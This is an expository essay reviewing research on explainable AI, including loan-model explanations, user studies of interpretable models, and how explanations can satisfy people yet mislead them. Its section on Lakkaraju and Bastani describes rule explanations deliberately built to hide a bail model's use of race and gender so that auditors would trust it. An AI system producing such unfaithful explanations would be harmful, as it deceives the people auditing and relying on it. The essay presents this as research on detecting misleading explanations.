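| Why did you refuse me instead of approving me? | The same applicant with a score of 0.85 | Using 90% of the limit instead of 27%, or having 2 years of history instead of about 8¼ |
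| Why did you approve my neighbour and not me? | Nine years of history, 90% of the limit, no missed payments (probability 0.73) | Credit history only |
| Why did you approve me last year and not now? | One year of history, 10% of the limit, no missed payments (probability 0.73) | Credit use only, since the history has improved |

Every row has the same applicant and formula. The Shapley values from the comparison with the average applicant explain why this person scored lower than average, a fourth question that few applicants would ask.

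A system therefore has to find out what its user expected. It can ask, or it can assume that the user has a normal case in mind, such as a typical healthy person when a patient asks about a glaucoma diagnosis. It should then describe only how the actual case differs from the expected one. If it gave two complete explanations instead, the user would have to compare them.

Some philosophers doubt that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber think people also ask plain questions out of curiosity, and that these require an unbroken chain of causes. A validator who wants to know everything that went into a score is asking this kind of question. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites another sceptic, Ruben, who thinks traditional theories of explanation can handle contrasts. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) describes a study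 in which people used an AI system that classified text. An explanation of the actual result suited them when the output matched their expectations, but when it didn't, neither that nor a counterfactual explanation seemed to work, even though surprising results are supposed to make people want a contrast.

### What the applicant can change

People also leave out most of the causes they know about. Miller mentions a well-known experiment that used a short story about a fatal car crash. The story contains over 20 events and 30 causes, but readers explain the crash with only a few. People tend to choose abnormal causes, which is why they blame the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on faulty seals and not on the oxygen in the air. They also focus on what somebody could have controlled. In a study by Girotto and colleagues, a man gets home too late to save his wife because he stopped at a bar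 and had three delays he couldn't help, such as unusual traffic. Participants overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar when asked which event they would undo.

This preference suggests that the bank should talk about credit use, even though history makes the largest contribution to the low score. The applicant needs about 1.25 more points. If ΔH is the number of extra years of history and ΔU is the cut in credit use, approval requires

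0.2ΔH + 2.0ΔU ≥ 1.25

Cutting credit use to 27% is enough, and so is waiting a little over six years, but the applicant can also combine the two. Each year of history offsets ten percentage points of credit use, so after one year 37% would be low enough.

The list of contributions leaves all of this out, although every number on it is correct. It measures the distance from the average applicant, but this applicant needs to know the distance to the threshold. An average history would raise the probability only to 0.69, and average credit use would raise it only to 0.65, so the bank would still refuse the applicant if either of the two largest contributions disappeared. The formula also doesn't show which inputs a person can change. Someone might pay down a credit card in weeks, but they would have to wait six years for six more years of history. A designer has to supply that knowledge, along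 with some idea of how difficult each change would be. If the credit limit is $5,000, getting to 27% means repaying $3,150, which someone who needs a loan may not have.

The experiments behind this advice involved imagined accidents, so applying their results to credit decisions is an extrapolation. Leaving causes out can also make an explanation less helpful. Kulesza and colleagues gave people explanations of song recommendations that varied in soundness (whether what they said was correct) and completeness (whether they covered all the causes). Participants liked sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for clarification more often. People formed the most accurate mental models, or internal pictures of how the system works, from explanations that were both sound and complete, but these took more effort to use. The researchers advised designers to make explanations sound and complete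 without overwhelming people, and left them to find the balance.

### Causes and conversation

Miller's third finding is that statistics make poor explanations unless they come with a cause. A student who asks why they got 50% on an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most students got the same. Similarly, a bank that tells an applicant "60% of people like you fail to repay" has only repeated the model's output.

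Naming a cause requires some care, because what caused the refusal may not cause people to default. Suppose the applicant owes $4,500 and the card company raises the limit from $5,000 to $17,000. Credit use falls to 26% and the bank approves the loan, although the applicant still owes $4,500.

The fourth finding is that explaining is a form of conversation. People expect a speaker to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say no more than the listener needs. Slugoski and colleagues asked participants to explain why a boy called George had assaulted someone at school. Participants talked about the circumstances of the fight if they thought their partner already knew about George, and about George if they thought their partner already knew the circumstances.

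Because listeners assume that a speaker has a reason for mentioning something, irrelevant details can mislead them. Tetlock and Boettger told people that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. Adding irrelevant facts about the student made the predictions less extreme. In a follow-up, the researchers told participants that the facts had been chosen at random, and the effect disappeared. If a bank lists forty inputs to a decision in order to look transparent, customers may therefore give too little weight to the two that mattered.

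On the conversational view, a designer should build a system that tracks what the user already knows and allows follow-up questions. Miller also warns against explaining every decision, since users need fewer explanations as they learn the system. The philosopher Douglas Walton suggests that the explainer end by testing whether the listener can answer a new question, instead of asking whether they understood.

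### Measuring whether it worked

Psychologists who worked on DARPA's programme turned these ideas into a set of measurements. In *Measures for explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) start from the assumption that instruction gives users a first mental model of a system, explanations and experience improve it, and a better mental model leads to better performance and more appropriate trust. They admit that this account is too simple as psychology, but it shows which steps to measure.

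| Measure | Who judges | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness | Researchers who did not build the system | Seven yes-or-no questions about the explanation |
| Satisfaction | Users who have worked with the system | Seven statements, each rated from 1 to 5 |
| Mental model | Researchers, from what users say and do | Predicting outputs, thinking aloud, drawing diagrams, finding planted errors |
| Trust | Users, preferably more than once | Eight statements, each rated from 1 to 5 |
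| Joint performance | Researchers, from the results of user and system together | Success, errors, speed and time taken to learn |

Only an explanation's goodness can be judged without a user. The checklist includes questions about whether the explanation is detailed enough and whether it helps people use the system. These questions are almost the same as those on the satisfaction scale, so a researcher filling in the checklist is in effect guessing how users will respond. None of the questions is about whether the explanation matches what the model computed.

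Satisfaction with an explanation is easy to measure but is weak evidence of understanding. Hoffman and colleagues warn that people can feel satisfied when their understanding is patchy or wrong. Researchers still use self-ratings. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, measured how explanations written by a language model affected perceived understanding and perceived trust.

To find out what someone understands, a researcher has to give them a task. The researcher could ask a loan officer who has read the letter about 27% to predict the decision for another applicant, say how confident they are and give a reason. A good test case is the applicant who used only 20% of the limit but had missed a payment, since nothing in the letter suggests that the bank would refuse. Researchers can also break a user's explanation of the system into separate claims and count how many match an expert's.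 The expert version of a short explanation of a car's cruise control contains six such claims.

Different tests of understanding can give different results. In one study, people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behavior any better. In another, people ran a simulated factory well despite having limited or mistaken ideas about how it worked. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one method, and think 10 to 12 participants can be enough for this part of a study.

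Trust is harder to interpret because more of it isn't always better. The scale includes the statement that the user can count on the tool "to be correct all the time", which users of a fallible tool should disagree with. The scale measures how much people trust a system, so researchers need other data to judge whether that much trust is appropriate. If a model makes 20 mistakes in 100 recommendations and a loan officer accepts 95 of the recommendations, the officer has accepted at least 15 mistakes and is relying too much on the model, regardless of their answers to the questionnaire.

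The last measure is how well the person and the system perform together, which can usefully be compared with how well they perform when the system's explanations are switched off. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the most powerful test may be whether people choose to adopt the system, but they also note that many users will adopt one whose explanations are shallow, so adoption is a better measure of demand than of understanding. None of the measures has a fixed passing score. A 90% success rate would be poor for a hand surgeon who treats carpal tunnel syndrome but extraordinary for a spinal surgeon, so someone has to set the standard for each use.

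These measures suit a loan officer better than a refused applicant, who isn't using the model to do a task. For the applicant, a sensible test might be whether they know what to change and whether a later application succeeds.

### Helping people explain it to themselves

People learn more when they have to explain something themselves. Trying to explain also shows them what they don't know, since people often overestimate how well they understand a complex system until they try to explain it. In a series of studies that Hoffman and colleagues describe, participants watched software agents play a strategy game. Every few moves, the researchers paused the game and asked participants to predict what an agent would do next, and then to explain its choices.

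Mueller, Veinott and colleagues built their Self-Explanation Scorecard around this idea. Developers use the scorecard to rate the information a system gives people to reason with. Surface features, such as a heat map over an image, come near the bottom. Examples of the system's successes and accounts of how it works rank higher. Examples of its failures and comparisons between cases rank higher still, and the top level is information that helps users work out why the system failed. The list of loan contributions would get a low rating. A bank could do better by showing its staff two similar applicants with different outcomes, or people it had refused who went on to repay other lenders.

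The scorecard responds to the charge that XAI projects often start from an untested idea of what a good explanation is. For example, a developer who produces a heat map assumes that people will understand a decision if they can see which pixels mattered. A system could provide everything on the scorecard and still confuse its users, so testing is still necessary.

### The gist and the exact number

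Even if the bank's letter gives the right figure, the applicant may not use it. According to fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of memory and decision-making, people store both the exact details of information and its gist, or basic meaning. They form the gist while storing the details, rather than working it out from them later. When making a decision, they prefer to use the least precise version that still separates their options, such as "some" against "none" or "more" against "less". They turn to the exact numbers only if these comparisons aren't enough.

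Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies the theory to AI for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One example concerns invented classifiers that detect malicious behaviour online, where accuracy is the share of cases a classifier gets right. One has an accuracy of 26.7% and another has 52.4%. A novice would pick the second. But if there are two equally common classes, tossing a coin gives 50%, so the gist of 52.4% is "no real ability". The classifier at 26.7% is wrong so consistently that reversing all its answers would make it right 73.3% of the time. An expert therefore sees that the lower number belongs to the more useful classifier. (The expert should also ask how many cases there were. Four right answers out of 15 is 26.7% too, and coin-tossing does that badly or worse about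 6% of the time.)

Broniatowski reports that experts in a field rely on gist more than novices do, because they know which details they can ignore. People who are good with numbers can get meaning from percentages that others can't, and some people enjoy mental effort more than others. No single format will suit everyone, and Broniatowski even separates "interpretation", which conveys the gist, from "explanation", which describes the mechanism.

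Choosing a gist for someone else involves a value judgement. In another of the report's examples, a system estimates a 5% to 10% chance that a patient's infection is bacterial and recommends against antibiotics. The suggested gist is that the drugs have virtually no chance of helping and could do harm. But a doctor with a frail patient might decide from the same estimate that it's better to be safe than sorry. Similarly, an applicant could reduce the loan letter to "borrow less and they'll say yes", which is wrong for anyone with a missed payment and a short history.

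### One output, two kinds of reader

Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, proposed giving the same explanation to people with different backgrounds to see whether they understood it differently. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, ran such an experiment with 96 students on a university AI course and 83 online workers with no knowledge of programming or AI. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food.

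All three robots ran the same program and made the same moves. The program estimated the future reward from each possible move, a number called a Q-value, and chose the move with the highest. One robot gave reasons in ordinary language. Another only announced its moves, with sentences such as "I will move right". The third displayed the Q-values without labels. Participants ranked the robots on understandability, intelligence, friendliness, their confidence in each one and their willingness to give it a second chance, and explained every ranking in writing.

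The robot that gave reasons came first overall, with no significant difference between the students and the online workers. The students' odds of giving the robot with numbers a higher rank were about twice those of the online workers, who were more favourable to the robot that announced its moves. The students rated the numbers as more intelligent than the announcements, though they found them harder to understand. Many students thought the numbers, which were Q-values, would help them debug the robot, but Q-values show only which move the program prefers, not why. Some online workers were impressed because they couldn't understand the numbers, including one who "deemed it to be intelligent" for that reason.

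The researchers could not assign people to backgrounds at random, so something other than AI training may explain the difference. They also measured people's impressions, not whether they could predict what the robots would do. But the result is a warning to developers who test explanations on their colleagues. An AI student who later designs the bank's letter might add a table of weights in good faith, and applicants might trust the decision more because they can't understand the table.

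### Where truth comes in

A validator could accept all of this and still object that none of it makes an explanation true. For example, the most popular robot's reasons came from a separate neural network that produced plausible sentences in the style of a person thinking aloud. The program actually chose its moves using the unlabelled numbers. People preferred the explanation that was less closely connected to the computation, and the rankings could not have shown whether it was faithful.

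The explanations people prefer can also mislead them. Lombrozo asked participants to explain a patient's symptoms with either one disease or a combination of several. They favoured the single disease even when given information showing that the combination was more likely, though the information weakened their preference. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which discusses the robot experiment, raises the possibility that a dishonest developer could display manipulated numbers to win trust.

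Miller agrees that an explanation has to be true or likely, but says this isn't enough to make it good. However, Miller also suggests that if the aim is to gain a user's trust, a convincing explanation might sometimes be better than a more probable one. Jacovi and Goldberg, who warn against confusing plausibility with faithfulness, would consider that a serious mistake.

One compromise is to establish the true causes first and then select from them for the reader. This works for the loan because the bank can check every statement against a three-input formula. With a black box, the list of causes is itself an estimate. If that estimate is wrong, even a good selection from it will produce an explanation that is clear and relevant but false. Counterfactual explanations are easier to check, even for an opaque model. The bank can change credit use to 27%, run the model again and see whether it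 approves the loan. But this confirms only the effect of that one change, for that applicant and that version of the model.

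## Do people understand models that are built to be interpretable?

Rudin's case for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions depends on someone being able to follow them in practice. Researchers have tested this with members of the public, people who work in schools and property, and data scientists. Most of the results are disappointing, though they vary a good deal with who the participants were and what the researchers asked them to do.

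### Pricing apartments

The largest of these tests comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, who ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. Its simplest version was

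price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Two groups had this two-feature model, two had a version with eight features, and the fifth had no model. For each version, one group saw the weights and the other saw only the predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments. Any difference in behaviour therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

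After practicing on ten apartments, participants worked through twelve more. For each one, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see two weights guessed the model's predictions best, while those who could see eight did worst, even worse than those who saw none.

Understanding the small model did not help people use it better. Their final estimates were as far from the model's predictions as the other group's were from those of the hidden eight-feature model, although they said they were slightly more confident in their model (by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale). Most people would have made more accurate estimates by copying the model. The researchers planned for an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference between these two groups, so they could easily have missed a small benefit.

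The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model could not take into account. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the model priced at $1,516,000. People who could see the model's weights corrected this implausible price less than people who couldn't. The effect was small. Going by the published statistics, whether people could see the weights explains about 1% of the variation in their answers in the first experiment and about 3% in the second, which repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth. The other apartment was real and sold for about $649,000, but the model predicted $1,190,000. People who had a model estimated its price less accurately than people who didn't.

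Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights were distracting people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and this time seeing the weights had no detectable harmful effect. In the fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who got no warning, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the inflated predictions. The warning reduced the difference to practically zero for one odd apartment, and the difference was no longer significant for the other. This fits the distraction theory, but the warning also told people most of what they needed to notice. A real system would need a way to detect unusual cases before it could give such warnings.

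The experiments used a single neighbourhood and participants with no special training. The "black box" was the same kind of linear formula as the interpretable model, with its weights hidden. The experiments therefore test the effect of showing people a model's weights, not whether a simple model serves people better than a complex one with a post-hoc explanation.

### What a weight means in a logistic regression

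The apartment weights are in dollars, so an extra bathroom adds $350,000 to any apartment's predicted price. The weights in the bank's loan formula are harder to read because the score they add up to, z, is the logarithm of the odds of repayment (the log-odds). A missed payment subtracts 0.8 from z.

Suppose the refused applicant, who has a 40% chance of repaying, misses a payment. The odds are now 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. Subtracting 0.8 from their logarithm multiplies them by e^−0.8, or 0.45, which gives 0.30. Converting back, the probability is 0.30/1.30, or 23%. The missed payment costs this applicant 17 percentage points, but it would cost others more or less:

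| Applicant | Chance of repaying | After one more missed payment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years of history, 90% of limit used, none missed | 40% | 23% | −17 points |
| 5 years, 20% used, one missed | 69% | 50% | −19 points |
| 10 years, nothing used, none missed | 95% | 90% | −5 points |

The weight is −0.8 in every row, but the slope of the curve that turns scores into probabilities varies. The slope equals p(1 − p), where p is the current probability, so it is steepest at 50% and nearly flat close to 0% and 100%. For small changes, a reader can estimate the effect by multiplying the weight by p(1 − p). An extra year of history, for example, adds about five points (0.2 × 0.40 × 0.60) to the refused applicant's probability and less than one point for the applicant at 95%. Someone who has the list of weights but doesn't know their current probability can't work out the size of the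 effect.

Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, tested this on 36 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, the bank JPMorgan Chase. Their alternative is a linearised additive model, which replaces the S-shaped curve with a straight line and cuts it off at 0 and 1:

probability = 1/2 + z/5.2

Among curves made of three straight pieces, this one has the smallest squared error. For the loan it gives

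probability = 0.692 + 0.038H − 0.385U − 0.154M

A missed payment now lowers a person's score by about 15 points if the result stays between the two cut-offs, and readers can see this without using logarithms.

Participants saw the weights of a small logistic regression beside those of its linearised version, along with an input and both outputs. The researchers then changed the input and asked which way each output would move and by how much. Participants predicted the direction correctly more often with the linearised model, by 3 to 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The gap was 23 to 50 points for the size of the change, where the most common answer for the logistic model was "don't know". Most participants still said that neither model was easier to use, while thirteen preferred the linearised model and one preferred the logistic model.

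This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests, because the researchers did not tell participants what kind of model the weights belonged to. A practitioner who knows that a model is a logistic regression can get the right answer with a calculator by following the steps above. The experiment shows that weights are a poor explanation when they come without the function that uses them. A bank that published its model's weights to be transparent could easily make the mistake of leaving out the function.

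The straight line also loses some information. On public credit and bankruptcy data, the linearised models ranked borrowers by risk almost as well as the originals, losing at most 0.003 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The loss is small because a straight line keeps everyone in the same order until it reaches a cut-off. The probabilities change more. When the original model puts someone above 93% or below 7%, the linearised model gives 100% or 0%, and on data from the lender Lending Club this happened to about 80% of the predictions from the more elaborate models. A lender that charges riskier borrowers more interest would need the lost detail.

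### Data scientists and their charts

Specialists who build models may do better with good charts than people outside the field do with weights. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Six had an additive model, and five had charts of Shapley values for a more complex model.

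The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. In one, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values, which produced a spike in the chart at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything suspicious, even though the researchers counted any expression of confusion as noticing. One participant saw the spike and accepted it, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in their own understanding at 5.6 out of 7.

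A later survey of 197 data scientists used the same models and charts. Participants with the additive model answered factual questions about the charts more accurately and with less mental effort than those with the Shapley charts. This favours the additive model, but the two groups also had different underlying models and chart designs, so the survey compared two whole software packages.

Few people in either group could accurately say what the score axis meant. The figure was 5.6% for a chart of a single prediction and 1.9% for each of the other two kinds of chart. About half got it completely wrong, and many of these mistook the scores for the model's predictions. Additive models usually give scores in log-odds when they predict a yes-or-no outcome, which probably added to the confusion.

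Kaur and colleagues also gave about half of the respondents charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable, and the drop was larger among those with the additive model. But they were no less likely to call the model ready for use. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of respondents rated it above the midpoint for readiness. Those with more experience of machine learning gave lower ratings.

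### Comparing open and closed models

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared interpretable models with a black box. They surveyed 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property. One set of models predicted which students would fail, and the other predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant used one interpretable model (a linear regression with its formula or a decision tree with its diagram) and one random forest, a black box that combines many trees. Only some participants saw a Shapley chart with the forest, but all saw which features mattered most to the model overall.

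Participants were not significantly better at predicting what the interpretable models would do (p = 0.30 in both surveys) or at naming the most important feature (p = 0.09 and 0.11). They also found the interpretable models more confusing. These results do not establish that the two kinds of model are equally easy to understand, because each participant did each task only once per model, so the measure is coarse.

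Combining the two interpretable models also hides a large difference between them. In the housing survey, 71 of the 84 people with the linear formula correctly named the most important feature. The 76 people with the decision tree mostly split between three features, and the most popular got only 30 votes, so at most two in five were right. Many seem to have picked whatever was at the top of the diagram or at the end of a branch. Bell and colleagues admit that their question was also confusing, because it showed one house or student but asked about the model as a whole.

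They conclude that people can understand what a system does without understanding how it works, as they do with a television. This is plausible for easy cases. Someone who knows only that the bank gives the most weight to heavy borrowing will predict many of its decisions correctly, but will probably be wrong about an applicant it refuses over a single missed payment. A person checking a system for mistakes needs to understand such cases.

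The study partly supports Rudin's claim about accuracy. In both settings, the best interpretable model came within about one percentage point of the best black box in overall accuracy. But tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, and among the quarter that each model ranked highest, the best black box was right 85% of the time and the best interpretable model 78%.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seeing inside a model makes people more willing to use it. In the experiment, 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time, with a bonus for accuracy. All could get help from the same additive model, but only half saw its curves. Among the 180 people who had to choose between relying on the model and working alone, 63.9% of those who saw the curves chose the model, compared with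 60.2% of those who didn't. Average error was 109 bicycles with the curves and 116 without. Neither difference was significant. Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51% to 74%.

Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to reliably detect an effect on error as small as the one they observed. Participants also saw the curves only once, before predicting, and nobody checked whether they had studied them. The experiment is consistent with the apartment results on following advice, but it did not test whether people would benefit from curves they could consult during the task.

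### The case for openness anyway

Someone who holds the model-centred view can accept nearly all of these results and still insist on interpretable models, because an open model lets somebody find and correct its mistakes, even if most users gain nothing from seeing inside it. The best example comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' own study. To test whether people catch errors, they needed apartments that their model would badly misprice, and they found them by reading the weights. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever else the apartment has, so it was bound to overvalue a tiny apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers could use this number to predict where the model would fail, although it seems to have distracted their participants. They acknowledge that finding such apartments would have been harder with a black box.

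The loan formula has a similar weakness. Each year of credit history adds 0.2 to the score, without limit, so a customer with 30 years of history, half their credit limit in use and six missed payments scores 1.0 + 6.0 − 1.0 − 4.8 = 1.2. That score corresponds to a 77% chance of repaying, so the bank approves the loan. A validator can discover this by hand, without any data, and stop counting history after, say, 15 years. Customers can benefit from this correction without understanding the formula.

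Defenders of interpretable models can also blame the way the models are displayed. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) treats interpretability as a mathematical property that researchers can check without a user study once the premises are fixed. Choosing the premises and presenting the model are separate decisions that do need testing on people. Researchers can often choose a more readable model as well, since *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models with similar accuracy can look different when plotted. The fourth apartment experiment supports this defence, because a warning in red helped people correct the model's errors even though the model had not changed.

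These replies answer much of the evidence from the apartment and bicycle experiments. The participants did not have the expertise a bank would require to validate a model, and whether people choose to use a model is weak evidence of whether an expert could audit it.

The replies are less convincing against the study by Kaur and colleagues, which tested the kind of people who would do the auditing. The chart showed a spike at age 38 and one of the questions was about age, yet seven of the 11 data scientists missed the spike or explained it away. Professional validators would have more time and know their data better, and the survey suggests that experience makes people more cautious. But none of these experiments gave auditors the same faulty model in open and closed form and counted the faults they found. It is reasonable to believe that openness helps auditors, but the support so far comes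 more from good examples than from controlled tests.

If every failure is blamed on the display and never on the model, no experiment could show that a model is hard to understand. Anyone who claims a model is interpretable should name a display and a group of readers, and predict that those readers will succeed with it. *The Standard Interpretable Model* accepts that user studies can refute claims of this kind.

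A designer also can't always improve the display without changing the model. Dervovic and colleagues made the weights readable by changing the model's probabilities. If the bank adopted their version and kept its threshold of 0.70, the refused applicant would have to cut credit use to 18% instead of 27%. The bank could avoid this by lowering the threshold to about 0.663, but only if somebody noticed that the simpler formula had changed who gets a loan.

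## Can an explanation satisfy people and still mislead them?

In the apartment experiments, people who could see a model's two weights were slightly more confident in the model but did not use it any better. Results like this are a problem for the human-centred view, because many studies measure an explanation's success by asking people how they feel about it. If trust and a sense of understanding rise whether or not the explanation is good, developers can't learn much from the answers.

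### Reasons with nothing in them

In a psychology experiment, Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone else go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush. But 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a photocopier.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with software. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to use a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten participants got no explanations. Ten got real ones, which described how the app turned age, weight and height into a calorie target and gave the certainty of each recommendation. The other ten got empty ones, such as "We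 need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

Two of the ten people who got no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations. Nine agreed in the group that got empty explanations, and all ten agreed in the group that got real ones. Eight people in each of the two groups that got explanations thought their scope and content were just right.

The explanations may also have changed what people chose. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Four people given empty explanations chose it, as did four given real ones, but nobody chose it without an explanation. If explanations had no effect, all eight people who chose the salad would be in those two groups only about 2% of the time. But that calculation covers a single result, picked out afterwards because it was striking, and Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were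 so small. They suggest that future studies compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none, as medical trials compare a drug with a placebo.

The effect may not be universal. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI's predictions if they were given plausible but unfaithful explanations than if they were given none. Participants tended to rely on their own intuition. People with an opinion about a song can compare a bad reason with it, but few people have an opinion about how an app should calculate calories.

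### Rules that hide what the model uses

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, set out to build explanations that would mislead people who knew the subject. They showed 47 law students 37 facts that a model could use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted the model to ignore race and gender and to use previous jail terms and failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored jail terms and failures to appear.

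To explain this model, they adapted an algorithm that searches for a short set of if-then rules that imitate a model's predictions. They excluded race and gender from the rules and made the algorithm favor rules that mentioned the two facts the students approved of. The resulting rules matched the model's predictions for 98.2% of the defendants in the test data.

In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

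| What students saw | Match with the model | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the approved facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the approved facts | 98.2% | 88% |

Each row had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9% and 88% is much too wide to be due to chance. The researchers had also warned everyone that the explanations described correlations, not causes.

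Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation that agrees with a model on all the data can hide what the model uses. In their proof, two inputs, one forbidden and one permitted, are always equal in the data. The model uses the forbidden input and the explanation uses the permitted one, so their predictions on the data never differ. For instance, suppose everyone in one district of a city used over 80% of their credit limit and nobody elsewhere did. A bank that refused applicants for living in that district could truthfully report that a rule about credit use matched every decision it had made.

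Rudin's argument that a perfect imitation would be the same function as the model still holds, because it concerns every possible input. The two rules would give different results as soon as someone in the district paid off a credit card. But researchers usually measure how well an imitation matches the model on existing data, so the experiment is also evidence against a common model-centred test. Letting people ask questions may help. Six more students could explore the model interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it.

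### Feeling that you understand

People tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for this illusion in people who had studied explanations of loan decisions.

A random forest predicted whether borrowers would miss a payment. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests. Cells were red for facts that raised the predicted risk and blue for facts that lowered it, with shading based on Shapley values. Participants could load more requests or invent a borrower and see the prediction. A moderator supervised 40 participants, and another 107 worked online by themselves. At each stage, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7.

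The online participants gave these average ratings:

| Stage | Rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 4.61 |
| After answering eight questions about its predictions | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many answers were right | 3.64 |

On average they got 2.66 of the eight questions right, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing. The supervised participants spent more than twice as long on the explanations but got only 2.85 right. Their confidence fell earlier, when they had to put their understanding into words.

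Answering the questions did not lower the ratings in either group. People realised how little they could predict only after seeing their results, and users of a real system rarely get such feedback. A researcher who had stopped after the second stage would have reported that the explanations improved understanding. The explanations may have improved it slightly, but the study can't show this because everyone who took the test had seen explanations first.

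*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) links these feelings to decisions. Participants who trusted the AI more, and those who found its explanations more useful, were more willing to accept its advice whether it was right or wrong, so they did no better overall. Participants who did well on a test of which inputs mattered made better decisions. These are correlations, and people who do well on tests may also be more careful in general.

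### Why ratings and practice tasks failed

When researchers test an explanation on a simpler task than the one it is for, they usually ask people to predict the model's output. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) examined whether this substitute gives the same answer as real decisions.

The study's simulated AI judged from photographs of 24 meals whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. It was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the meals' fat content themselves, 65 of them with both the AI's advice and its explanations.

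| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred when predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred when judging the meals | 37% | 63% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Preferences and trust both reversed between the two tasks. People who had to predict the AI did equally well with both kinds of explanation, so that experiment did not show that one kind would help people catch mistakes better. Ratings from the real task were also a poor guide, because people trusted the ingredient lists more and found them more helpful even though they missed more of the AI's errors with them. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

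Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is mental effort. People who have to predict the AI must study the explanation, while people judging a meal can skip it and accept the advice. A list of ingredients may look competent at a glance, but working through it means estimating the fat in every item, and participants who predicted the AI found the lists more demanding than the similar meals. Thinking aloud also seems to change how much effort people make. When 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had when predicting the AI.

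The explanations helped somewhat. People who had them judged 74% of the meals correctly, compared with 68% for people who had only the AI's advice and 46% for people who had no AI. But anyone who accepted every recommendation would have judged 75% correctly.

### Accepting advice, right or wrong

The meal study points to a flaw in much of the older evidence. When an AI is far more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will improve their results. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone judged 51% of cases correctly, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. An explanation that raised the last figure might have helped people think about the reviews, or it might only have persuaded them to follow the AI without thinking.

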